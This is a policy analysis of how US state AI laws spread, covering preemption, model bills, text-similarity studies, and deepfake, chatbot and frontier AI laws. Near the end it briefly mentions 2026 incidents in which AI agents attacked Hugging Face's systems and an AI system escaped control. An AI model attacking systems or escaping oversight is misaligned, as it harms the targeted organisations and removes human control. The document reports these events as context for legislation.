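New York's amended law has a similar clause, but the two states might not accept the same federal rule. The June draft's 15-day deadline matches California's, but New York's is 72 hours, and the state could reasonably find 15 days too slow to be equivalent. California officials might also have doubts, because the draft omitted deception by a model from its list of incidents. Even if both states accepted a federal reporting rule, California's clause would not release a developer from publishing a safety framework.

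### Whether the threat of preemption changed state laws

The threat did not stop the three states that have acted. California passed SB 53 two months after the moratorium failed. Governor Hochul signed RAISE the same month as Trump's executive order, and Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law about a month after the Great American AI Act appeared. More states might have acted without the threat, but there is no way to observe that.

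Utah's failed bill, which the White House opposed, is the most likely case of federal pressure preventing a state law. But many bills fail without federal opposition. All three adopters have Democratic governors, and Republican legislators are more likely to defer to a Republican president. Republican legislators may also be less inclined to copy California, because state policies now closely follow party lines.

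The threat of preemption can also speed up adoption. North Carolina's localities hurried to pass smoking rules before the state's bar on local rules took effect, and those rules survived because they came first. The June draft would have given states no such reason to hurry, since it would have stopped them from enforcing old laws as well as new ones. If the July bill spared existing duties, states would have a reason to legislate quickly.

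The evidence that the threat encouraged similar texts is slightly better. MultiState predicted in advance that New York would match California, partly to answer the complaint about a patchwork, so this explanation was not invented afterwards. But Hochul also had her own objection to the legislature's version, and copying SB 53 was the easiest way to get a law that developers would tolerate.

Companies had their own reasons to encourage matching laws. OpenAI has urged states to "continue aligning on the core elements" that California, New York and Illinois share, as a route to a national standard. A legislator who followed that advice might have been responding to the threat of preemption, the company's lobbying or both. Records of negotiations over the bills could help distinguish these motives, especially if they showed that sponsors dropped a clause because they expected Congress to override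 it.

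## Are legislatures copying each other, or the same outside authors?

State laws can become similar even if no legislator reads another state's statute. A company may give the same advice in every state, an advocacy group may hand out a draft, or an event may alarm every legislature at once. The cause of the similarity affects whether the laws will stay alike and whom they serve.

If Illinois legislators copied New York's law, the two texts will probably diverge. But elected officials at least made the compromises that Illinois copied, though they made them for New York's voters. If both legislatures worked from one outside group's draft, the group can send both of them an update, which may keep the laws alike for longer. But neither state's voters chose the group that decided what went into the draft. If an event such as a frightening accident led each legislature to write its own law, the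 laws would probably cover the same subject in different words. They would be less coherent, but each would reflect its own state's politics.

### Estimating a neighbor's influence

Researchers often look for influence between states with event history analysis, the method behind Berry and Berry's lottery study. Each observation is one state in one year, and a state leaves the data once it adopts. A simple version of the model is:

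logit(h) = a + b × (state traits) + c × (share of neighbors that have adopted)

Here h is the chance that a state without the law adopts it that year, and logit(h) is the natural logarithm of the odds, h ÷ (1 − h). The model uses odds because adding directly to a probability could push it above 100 percent. The baseline is a, the effect of traits such as income or party control is b, and the effect of neighbors is c.

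Suppose a state with no adopting neighbors has a 5 percent chance of passing the law this year. Its odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. If c is 2 and half the neighbors have adopted the law, the logarithm of the odds rises by 2 × 0.5 = 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The odds become 0.143, and the chance rises to 0.143 ÷ 1.143, or about 12.5 percent. If all the neighbors had adopted it, the chance would be 28 percent.

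A shared shock can produce a positive c even if states don't influence each other. Suppose no state pays attention to any other, but news about AI accidents makes every legislature more worried each year, raising its chance of adopting the law by two percentage points a year. The share of neighbors with the law also rises because time has passed.

| Year | Each state's chance of adopting | Average share of neighbors that already have the law |
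|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 7% | 5% |
| 3 | 9% | 12% |
| 4 | 11% | 20% |
| 5 | 13% | 28% |
| 6 | 15% | 38% |

A researcher who left the growing worry out of the model would estimate c at about 3. That would look like strong influence between neighbors, although there was none.

The usual remedy is to give each year its own baseline, so that the model compares states only with others in the same year. In the example, c would then fall to about zero. But separate baselines don't remove the effect of a shock that affects one region more than others, or of a lobbyist who visits neighboring states in turn.

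A model based on neighboring states would be useless for frontier AI laws. California, New York and Illinois had no neighbors with such laws when they acted, so the model would show no influence, even though New York and Illinois plainly reused California's text. A researcher could look at states controlled by the same party instead, but three adoptions are too few to estimate anything, so the wording of the laws is better evidence.

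### Matching texts

The largest comparison of AI bills with outside groups' drafts is *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). It compares 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, with three drafts. One draft reportedly came from Workday, a large human resources company. The others came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), whose members are companies and mostly Republican state legislators, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

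The researchers split each text into sentences and ignored any with fewer than ten words. They then scored pairs of sentences by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. Roughly speaking, two sentences of 100 characters are 80 percent similar if replacing 20 characters makes them identical. A bill counted as highly similar to a draft if at least ten of the draft's sentences reached 80 percent.

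| Outside draft | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At most 25 of the bills, or 1.4 percent, closely followed one of these drafts. One was the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress that matched the Lawyers' Committee's draft almost sentence by sentence but omitted the draft's title on data security. The ACLU had endorsed that bill, so it had a stake in the subject, but the researchers applied the same test to all three drafts. ALEC finished its draft only in August 2024, which may explain its low count. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition in 2024 may have contributed to the fall in bills resembling Workday's draft.

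Copying may be more common than the low total suggests. The researchers searched for text from three drafts and did not use SB 1047 as a template, so their counts can't show how often legislators copied one another. Their data also end before SB 53 took its final form. For the 245 longest bills, they kept only the passages around AI-related terms, so they would have missed copied sentences elsewhere in those bills.

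Sentence matching also misses copies that a drafter has reworded. To address this, Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, had people sort 4,721 pairs of subsections from bills in Congress into five classes, from identical to unrelated, then trained language models on those judgments and on artificial examples. Such a model can recognize the same idea in different words. But a shared idea is weaker evidence of copying than shared wording, since two drafters can reach the same idea independently.

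Conversely, a small edit can change a law's meaning while barely lowering its similarity score. Changing "shall" to "may" in a 100-character sentence leaves the two versions about 97 percent similar but turns a duty into an option.

A match also can't show who copied whom. Three bills from 2023 resembled the Workday draft, which became public only in March 2024. Pham and colleagues do not know whether legislators had seen the draft privately or Workday had based it on their bills.

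### Which legislatures copy

Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, studied copying between states directly. They gathered nearly 400 bill texts on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, and compared each state's law with the most similar law that another state had already passed. Their measure, cosine similarity, compares how often each word appears in two texts:

similarity = Σ(Aᵢ × Bᵢ) ÷ (√ΣAᵢ² × √ΣBᵢ²)

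Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the number of times word i appears in each text. The result is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. Word order does not affect the result, so "the developer shall notify the agency" and "the agency shall notify the developer" score 1, although they impose opposite duties.

Legislatures with small staffs, short sessions and low pay copied more. By this standard, New Hampshire had the least professional legislature and California had the most professional. The model predicts that a law passed in California would score about 21 points lower on a 0-to-100 similarity scale than one passed in New Hampshire. A lack of money for staff seemed the most likely reason, but that result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers relaxed some of the model's assumptions.

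Lack of time and staff is a poor explanation for New York's copying of SB 53, the most extensive copying of a frontier AI law so far. New York's legislature can meet all year and had already passed a bill of its own. Lack of time and staff may matter more if the law spreads to states whose legislatures meet for only a few months every two years.

Legislators who copy in a hurry can copy errors. Missouri's governor, Jay Nixon, once vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, a mistake legislators had copied from an ALEC draft. Copied laws may also work less well. Jansa compared organ donor laws with registration data and found "about a 12% reduction in success" where states had copied more, according to Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022). But Jansa added that having the policy at all achieved most of the benefit.

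The text that legislators copy may not come from another state. In an earlier study of two issues, which Jansa and a coauthor described for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2015), state legislators tended to work from interest groups' model bills rather than other states' laws. Similar statutes on those issues were a sign that legislatures had used the same draft, not that they had learned from each other's experience.

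### Interest groups' bills

ALEC is the best-studied source of such drafts. Conservative activists founded it in 1973, and about a third of all state legislators were members at the time of Hertel-Fernandez's study, *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014). Companies and legislators write bills together in task forces, and ALEC's board approves them. Legislators paid $50 a year to belong, while companies paid $7,000 to $25,000, plus more if they sponsored events. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a legislator he would take ideas home from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

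Hertel-Fernandez used a leaked ALEC record of 231 state enactments in 1995 and a survey of legislators from the same year. ALEC's bills passed most often where legislators had little time for policy. The model predicts about 14 enactments in a state whose legislators spent the least time on it and two in a state whose legislators spent the most. Ideology mattered too. The gap between the least and most professional legislature was 11 bills in the most conservative state but three in the most liberal, which is too small to distinguish from chance. ALEC seems mainly to have helped sympathetic legislators do what they already wanted, and there is less evidence that it won over opponents.

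An outside group that drafts bills for many states can also produce more than a weak compromise among its members. Hertel-Fernandez notes that large business associations often settle for positions that none of their members will oppose. ALEC avoids this because companies can pursue their own aims in separate task forces. Private prison companies, for instance, worked through ALEC on bills for longer sentences. Bills drafted this way can give many states a coherent and demanding rule that serves a narrow interest.

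The practice extends well beyond ALEC. In 2019 *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation. The two newspapers compared nearly a million bills with known model legislation and found that, over eight years, legislators had copied at least 10,000 bills almost entirely from it. More than 2,100 of those became law. The reporters could detect only near-verbatim copies of drafts they already had, so the true number was higher.

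More than 4,000 of the copied bills benefited industry, but liberal groups and the Council of State Governments also supplied drafts. Some of the bills increased penalties for human trafficking or made voting easier for members of the military. The reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors, and half knew they had used model legislation. Another 20 did not know where their bill came from or said they had written at least part of it. A legislator who does not know who wrote a bill will have trouble judging whose interests it serves.

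### Shared text in AI guidance for schools

State education departments have also drawn on outside authors for their AI guidance. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) compared guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Twenty-eight of the 36 documents cite TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative that published a template. Wyoming's department used the template word for word, and West Virginia's and Utah's departments adapted it.

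The departments also cited one another 61 times, mostly in footnotes and lists of resources. A department acknowledged taking something specific in only eight cases, as North Dakota did with North Carolina's plan for introducing AI. Citations alone would have understated the borrowing, so the researchers also searched for shared wording and found thousands of ten-word phrases that appeared in more than one document.

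Departments in the same region did not use more similar sources, so geography was not the main influence. Party control, school spending and household internet access also had no clear relationship with the topics the researchers tested them against. States with more Native American students were more likely to discuss tribal communities, but the documents otherwise showed little sign of local needs.

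This is good evidence that a few outside organizations influenced many states at once, though it doesn't explain everything the documents have in common. The documents cited a federal privacy law more often than TeachAI, and two-thirds of the sources appeared in only one document each. Memon also helped write the guidance for Washington, one of the states that others cited most.

The borrowing affected whose concerns the documents reflected. Most urged schools to prepare students for jobs that use AI, while fewer than half discussed how to pay for it. No department named a parent as a contributor. Memon and colleagues think the emphasis on urgency may come less from corporate influence than from departments relying on outside groups for knowledge they lacked. But they warn that this reliance lets those groups promote AI tools before anyone has asked whether schools are ready for them.

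### The path of one number

One of the most widely shared parts of the frontier AI laws is a single number, the threshold of 10^26 operations, so matching whole sentences would miss it. The threshold comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which used it as a stopgap until the Commerce Department set its own technical criteria.

California's legislators put the same number in SB 1047 in 2024, so legislators elsewhere could still copy it after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. New York's legislators copied it that June, and California's SB 53 later repeated both the number and the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations". CSIS describes the order's threshold as the reference point for most of the state bills. A researcher who read only the California and New York bills might wrongly conclude that the number originated in California.

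CSIS cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, that three models had passed 10^26 operations by May 2026 and around fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 would therefore have covered about six times as many of these models as a threshold of 10^26. Most of the legislators who accepted the higher figure took it from a text that someone else had already written, so its wide adoption is not evidence that it separates dangerous models from safe ones.

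### Who else was in the room

In 2025, while states were debating their bills, Anthropic published a Frontier Model Transparency Framework, a proposal for legislators to use at the state, federal or international level. Most companies' safety frameworks instead describe their own practices. Anthropic's proposal would have required the largest developers to assess and reduce the risks of their models and publish their safety protocols.

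SB 53 resembles this proposal, but Anthropic did not originate the duty, because SB 1047 had already included a safety protocol requirement in 2024. SB 53 also goes further by requiring frameworks to cover the protection of model weights, which CSIS was surprised to find missing from Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic may have influenced the bill's chances more than its wording, by showing legislators that one large developer would accept a disclosure law.

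Legislators also work together across state lines, and CSIS reports that key state lawmakers coordinated on frontier AI. The best-known such group, led by Connecticut senator James Maroney, drew members from most states but dealt mainly with automated decisions in areas such as jobs and housing. A working group can produce similar bills in several states at once, much as a lobbyist's draft can. Unlike lobbyists, its members answer to voters, although they may still take their text from someone else.

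Some advocates and experts took part in debates over AI rules in more than one jurisdiction. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, co-sponsored SB 53, and Illinois legislators later amended their bill to meet its concerns. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European Union's code of practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned and vice-chaired a group working on the European code. CSIS adds that some of the civil society groups active in both California and the EU had the same philanthropic funders.

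These connections limit what shared wording can prove. The New York and Illinois laws both use the undefined term "large frontier model", which points to a common source. But an Illinois legislator may have found the term in New York's statute, or an advocate who had worked on both bills may have supplied it. Finding out which happened would require evidence beyond the enacted laws, and emails and early drafts could provide it.

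### Expertise and capture

Defenders of outside drafting argue that legislators need the help because passing a law takes ideas, research, witnesses and exact wording, and many have few staff to provide them. In the early 1990s ALEC claimed to answer 100 to 200 research requests a month, often within hours. Allison Anderman of the Giffords Law Center, which promotes gun control, told the Center for Public Integrity's partners, "This is how all laws are written."

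This argument is especially strong for frontier AI. Developers know how they test their models and which precautions are practical, and few people in state government do. A legislator who refused to consult developers might require a test that nobody can perform, or overlook one that every company already runs.

Critics reply that companies offer this help unevenly. Hertel-Fernandez argues that by supplying finished bills, businesses make the laws they favor easier to pass, but no others. Companies may also keep control of the text. *The New York Times* reported that ALEC's corporate members had sometimes blocked drafts that most of the legislators on a task force supported.

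Legislators may not be able to tell whether testimony is independent. A lawyer who testified in at least 13 states for ALEC's bill on asbestos lawsuits co-chaired ALEC's civil justice task force and was a paid consultant to a business lobby. In several of those states, lawmakers did not hear about the lawyer's connection to ALEC. The bill made it harder for people with asbestos-related cancer to sue, and 12 states enacted it.

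Companies influenced the frontier AI laws, but they didn't have the kind of control that ALEC's corporate members had. Illinois, for instance, enacted an audit requirement that companies had resisted in other states. Companies also faced more competition than ALEC usually did, because advocacy groups brought their own drafts and experts. That competition is only a partial safeguard, because advocacy groups are unelected too, and those with the same funders may agree with each other more than independent groups would.

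One advantage of copying another state's statute is that it usually comes with a public record, while an outside group's draft may come with only its author's arguments. A legislator in a small state who is considering SB 53 can read California's committee analyses, see which groups supported or opposed the bill, and compare its versions to find out what those groups got removed.

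## Why some AI rules spread and others stall

Most legislatures that could use a template don't, wherever it comes from. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, and many people expected other states to copy it. When Colorado replaced the law two years later, it had not yet taken effect, and no other state had enacted a close copy. Nearly every state had by then passed a law on deepfakes. Legislatures will tend to copy good rules if the features that help a rule spread also make it useful. Otherwise, the AI rules that most states share may do little about the most serious risks.

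### Five attributes of a policy

The sociologist Everett Rogers named five attributes of an innovation that affect how readily people adopt it. Relative advantage is how much better the innovation is than what it replaces, and compatibility is how well it fits existing practices and values. Complexity is how hard it is to understand and use. Observability is how easily other people can see its results. Trialability is how far people can test it before they commit, as a farmer might by sowing a new seed in one field. Rogers expected complexity to slow adoption and the other four to speed it.

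In *The role of policy attributes in the diffusion of innovations* (2011), Makse and Volden applied this list to 27 criminal justice policies in the American states between 1973 and 2002. They argued that earlier research had paid too little attention to the policies themselves. They found that a policy's attributes, including its advantage over earlier policies, its complexity and its compatibility with past practice, affected the chance that a state would adopt it.

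The result may not fully apply to AI. Criminal justice policies mostly govern what police, courts and prisons do, while AI rules often impose costs on companies, which can lobby against the rules in every state. Organized opposition is not a separate item on Rogers's list.

### Bills introduced and laws enacted

Legislators can propose many bills on a subject but enact few of them. Pham and colleagues also used software to sort their 1,804 AI bills from 2023 to early 2025 by subject.

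| Subject | Bills, including those in Congress | States with bills, counting the District of Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content and generative AI | 542 | 51 |
| AI task forces | 531 | 47 |
| Education | 335 | 41 |
| Consumer protection and system regulation | 319 | 37 |
| Health | 189 | 33 |
| Law enforcement | 144 | 32 |
| Social media safety | 106 | 24 |

Bills on consumer protection and system regulation include rules like Colorado's, which require audits or impact assessments for risky systems. These bills appeared in nearly three-quarters as many places as bills on synthetic content, such as deepfakes. The gap in enacted laws is far wider, so most of the difference arose after legislators introduced the bills.

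| Rule | First state law | States with a law |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit deepfakes | 2019 | 48 (August 2026) |
| Election deepfakes | 2019 | 31, of which courts have permanently blocked two (August 2026) |
| Companion chatbots | 2025 | 11 (June 2026) |
| Frontier AI transparency | 2025 | 3 (December 2026) |
| Independent verification organizations | 2026 | Connecticut, as a pilot program |
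| Colorado's 2024 model on discrimination | 2024 | None |

Massachusetts legislators introduced 119 of the 1,804 bills, more than legislators in any other state except New York. Yet the state had no election deepfake law in force in August 2026 because its Senate had not acted on the House's bills, according to *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026).

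The factors that lead legislators to propose a bill may also differ from those that lead them to pass it. In *Exposure to Neighbor Adoptions, Agenda Setting Behavior, and Policy Diffusion*, Makse studied media markets that cross state borders. Legislators whose local media exposed them to a neighboring state's new criminal justice law were more likely to sponsor a similar bill, though their colleagues could still vote it down.

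Counts from different groups are hard to combine because each group defines its own categories. *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026), from the University of Florida's Public Utility Center, lists only 64 of the bills introduced in 2025 under biometrics and deepfakes. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* counts 64 deepfake laws that states had already adopted by July 10 of that year.

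### Deepfake laws

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI to show something that never happened. California, Texas and Virginia passed the first deepfake laws in 2019, according to *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025). Few states followed at first, and only five had laws on election deepfakes before 2024 (Public Citizen, *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*).

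Then adoption sped up. Between January and July 2025, the number of states with laws on sexually explicit deepfakes rose from 32 to 45, and the number with laws on election deepfakes rose from 21 to 28. By August 2026, only Ohio and New Mexico had no law on sexually explicit deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026).

*Deepfakes and the Law*, by the University of Denver research group CAID, attributes this success to narrow bills that build on existing law. A legislator can name the victim, describe the harmful act and add a penalty to a statute on harassment or intimate images. In Rogers's terms, such a bill is simple and highly compatible. The advocacy group Public Citizen had also written a model law on intimate deepfakes that sponsors could use.

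Laws on election deepfakes restrict political speech, so most states chose a mild version. Of the 31 states with such laws in June 2026, 28 required a disclosure and three (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas) banned some deepfakes, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also lists Oregon among the states with bans. In many of the disclosure states, a campaign can show a fabricated confession as long as it carries a label.

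Even so, courts have found fault with several of these laws. Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of a California ban in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and blocked it permanently in August 2025. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reported that Hawaii's law was also blocked. In September 2026 a judge found that Montana's law was probably unconstitutional, although it only required disclaimers on negative advertisements, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

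The election laws spread widely without much evidence that they protect voters. When 18 states had them, Tech Policy Press called them "largely symbolic" and found no apparent prosecutions in the most recent elections. Some people may have obeyed the laws anyway, but nobody has shown how many. In *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) argue that many of these laws address the wrong problem. They write that election officials now worry less about fake candidate advertisements than about fake evidence of fraud, such as altered footage of ballot counting.

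### Companion chatbot laws

A companion chatbot is an AI system that simulates a continuing relationship with its user, for instance by remembering earlier conversations and asking about the user's feelings. Families of two teenagers who died by suicide sued the chatbot company Character.AI. State legislators had already begun drafting bills in response when the company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026).

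New York's chatbot law took effect in November 2025, as the ABA Journal reported, and California's SB 243 followed on January 1, 2026. By June, eleven states had chatbot laws, and a bill that would make Hawaii the twelfth was awaiting its governor's decision. Eichen and Leong (2026), lawyers at ZwillGen, describe the laws as "more alike than they are different". Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.

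All the companion chatbot laws require the operator to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. States have made small changes to these basic rules, as MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains. Five states require a reminder every three hours for all users that they are talking to a machine, and four require it only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Georgia and Washington extend the crisis rules to eating disorders.

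Oregon and Washington passed companion chatbot laws in March 2026, less than three months after California's took effect, so they could not have learned much from California's results (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). The idea was not limited to Democratic states, since Republican-led Idaho and Nebraska also acted that spring.

A referral to a crisis line could save a life, and the rule addresses the kind of harm that prompted it. But a chatbot can issue its reminders on time and still encourage a teenager to depend on it. Most states therefore also require operators to take reasonable steps to protect minors from manipulation and sexual content. Compliance with that requirement is harder to check than whether a reminder appeared.

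### Colorado's law and its would-be copies

Colorado's 2024 act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made or substantially influenced important decisions in areas like jobs, housing, education and health care. It gave developers and users a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and required risk-management programs and impact assessments. A large landlord that bought tenant-screening software from another company would have had to study the software's effects.

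Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI act despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Attempts to amend the act failed in the 2025 session. Legislators instead delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and Polis convened a work group in autumn 2025 to propose a replacement.

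In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in federal court. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, the first time the federal government had sought to invalidate a state AI law, according to LawFuel. Three days later, at the request of both sides, a magistrate judge temporarily stopped the state from enforcing the act. The court had not decided whether it was constitutional.

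Lawmakers introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. The House passed it by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the required impact assessments (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). Companies must instead give consumers notice and certain rights when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

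Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the law's replacement to concern about overregulation, and cites federal preemption efforts and a European agreement in May 2026 to delay the EU's AI Act. The European agreement cannot have started the process, because the work group had met months earlier. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many technology companies had also warned that the 2024 act would lead firms to avoid Colorado. The episode is closer to a race to the bottom than anything in the history of the frontier laws, although nobody knows how many firms would have left.

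Colorado's act had stalled as a template well before the lawsuit. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, HB 2094, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025 and the veto stood, according to the legal tracking site Ungovr. An early Texas bill also resembled Colorado's act, but the law Texas passed in 2025 bans only certain intentional misuses of AI, such as encouraging self-harm or setting out to discriminate unlawfully.

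In Connecticut, Senator James Maroney's broad AI bills passed the Senate in 2024 and 2025, but the House never voted on them. Maroney succeeded in 2026 with SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed on May 29. *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes SB 5 as a set of requirements for particular uses of AI. The law includes chatbot rules, and only the attorney general can enforce most of it. Connecticut's legislators passed many AI rules at once only after giving up on a single framework for all high-risk systems.

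### Independent verification organizations

An independent verification organization is a private body that a state approves to check whether AI models meet safety standards. The idea is a rival to both frontier transparency laws and the Illinois audit because it has private experts work out the detailed standards. Its main advocate is Fathom, a nonprofit that compares it to financial auditing and product certification. In Fathom's account, the state sets the safety goals, the organizations decide how to test for them, and companies volunteer for verification because it can help them in court.

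Connecticut is the first state to authorize a working version. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five organizations for a pilot program. An applicant must list the harms it wants to prevent, propose an acceptable level of each risk, and explain how it will measure whether a model stays within that level. Officials therefore choose among private proposals, which gives the organizations more influence over the goals than Fathom's summary suggests.

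An approved organization tests models from companies that ask for verification, and must reassess a model after a material change. The department can remove an organization whose methods prove deficient. Suppose a verified model gives advice that injures someone, who then sues. The company may offer the verification as evidence if the injury falls within the risks the verification covered. The company loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the organization or failed to make a required correction. Verification is no defense if the attorney general or a state agency brings the case.

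A developer that expects ordinary injury claims has a reason to seek evidence of its care. This incentive may be weak for catastrophic risk, because a disaster could cause far more damage than the company could pay for. Voluntary audits also can't make a company safer if it declines to buy one. Illinois avoids this problem by making its audits compulsory.

Virginia enacted only a study, though it is often counted as the other adopter. The bill as introduced would have let organizations apply for state licenses, according to LegiList's *SB 384* (2026). A Senate committee replaced that text on February 4, 2026. The final act (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) required a commission to report by November 1 on whether such a system was feasible. It passed 84–14 and 40–0, but those votes are weak evidence of how many legislators would have supported licensing.

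Connecticut's vote is also hard to interpret because the pilot passed in a consumer protection bill whose other subjects included interior designers, baby food and cannabis (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222*, 2026). The pilot cannot begin until October 1, 2027, and the department must evaluate it by the end of 2028, so states that copy it before then will be copying an untested design.

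### Which explanation fits best

The table rates four of these rules on Rogers's attributes. The ratings are rough, and anyone making them now already knows which rules spread.

| Attribute | Sexual deepfake laws | Chatbot laws | Colorado's 2024 act | Verification pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Close gaps in laws on intimate images | Add specific duties for a new product | Disputed, since discrimination law already existed | Unknown until the pilot runs |
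| Compatibility | High | Fairly high | Low for companies that had never assessed their software | Moderate |
| Complexity | Low | Moderate | High | High for the organizations, low for other companies |
| Observability | Harm easy to see, results harder | Harm easy to see, results harder | Harm and results both hard to see | Results may show in the evaluation |
| Trialability | Moderate | Moderate | Low | High |

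Visible victims are a strong explanation for the sexual deepfake and chatbot laws. A parent can testify about a child, but someone may never learn that a hiring program unfairly rejected them. The explanation also fits election deepfakes, because legislators run for office and can imagine themselves as the victims. But victims cannot fully explain what legislators propose, since there were almost as many bills on AI task forces, which had no particular victims, as on synthetic content.

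Cost to industry also matters, particularly how many industries bear it. Most deepfake laws punish the person who makes or shares the material. Colorado's act would have affected employers, lenders, landlords and hospitals as well as AI developers, which gave many organized groups a reason to oppose it. Chatbot laws also put duties on companies, and Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns of damages and possible class actions. These laws still passed, which suggests that a rule can pass despite industry's objections when the harm is vivid and fewer industries bear the cost.

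Complexity could also explain these cases, but it is hard to separate from cost. Colorado's act was complex partly because it covered so many kinds of decision, which was also why so many companies objected to it. Four kinds of rule are too few to show whether complexity or cost mattered more.

Party control explains less here than research on other recent policies would predict. Republican and Democratic states have both passed deepfake and chatbot laws. Party still affected votes, even where it didn't stop the bills. Only one Democrat voted against any of the 2025 election deepfake bills tracked in the R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025), and all the other opponents were Republicans. A Republican governor vetoed Virginia's version of the Colorado act, but Colorado's Democratic governor also had doubts about the original. All three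 frontier transparency laws so far, however, have come from states with Democratic governors.

Legislative staff seem to matter least. DellaVigna and Kim found that larger and richer states were only slightly more likely to originate policies. Short laws on deepfakes have reached nearly every legislature, including those that meet for only a few months a year. Staff may matter more for a rule like Colorado's, which a small office would struggle to adapt, but that act did not last even in Colorado.

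### Rules against rare disasters

A rule against rare catastrophic harm has a special problem with observability. If the rule works, nothing happens, and nothing would probably have happened that year without it either. Suppose that a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and a law halves the chance. The probability of ten years without a disaster is:

Without the law: 0.99^10 = 90.4 percent

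With the law: 0.995^10 = 95.1 percent

A safe decade is only about 1.05 times as likely with the law as without it, so it provides almost no evidence that the law works. A safe period would have to last about 595 years to be 20 times as likely with the law as without it. If police instead received 200 complaints a year about sexual deepfakes and a law halved them, officials could notice within a year or two.

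Deepfake and chatbot laws spread because legislators had seen the harm or could easily imagine it, not because they had seen good results. States copied chatbot rules within months, and election deepfake laws kept spreading without a record of prosecutions. Rules against catastrophe therefore seem to be at a disadvantage mainly because they have no identifiable victims to point to before a disaster happens. The difficulty of seeing whether such rules work may become a bigger problem later, when companies ask legislators to repeal them.

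Reports of near misses could partly make up for the lack of evidence about whether AI safety rules work. If developers had to report every theft of model weights and every serious loss of control, officials could see whether such events became rarer, though a fall in reports might also mean that companies had stopped looking for them. The three state frontier laws generally don't require developers to report thefts and losses of control that hurt nobody, so they miss much of this evidence.

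The incidents of 2026 made the danger easier to see, and there are good signs that they changed what politicians proposed. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that summer, California legislators proposed stricter rules, and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act cited an AI system's escape in support of that bill. The incidents have not yet led states to enact new frontier laws. Illinois passed its law in May, before the attack, and no state has added one since.

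That delay is weak evidence against an effect, because most legislatures had finished their regular sessions by summer. It may also matter that the attack, unlike the chatbot cases, harmed a company's computer systems, so no family could describe at a hearing what had happened to a child.

### Comparisons that could settle it

Researchers could test these explanations in the 2027 legislative sessions by asking specialists in January to rate each AI bill's complexity, cost and visible victims, then seeing which bills pass. Collecting the ratings before the votes would keep specialists from calling a bill complex because it failed.

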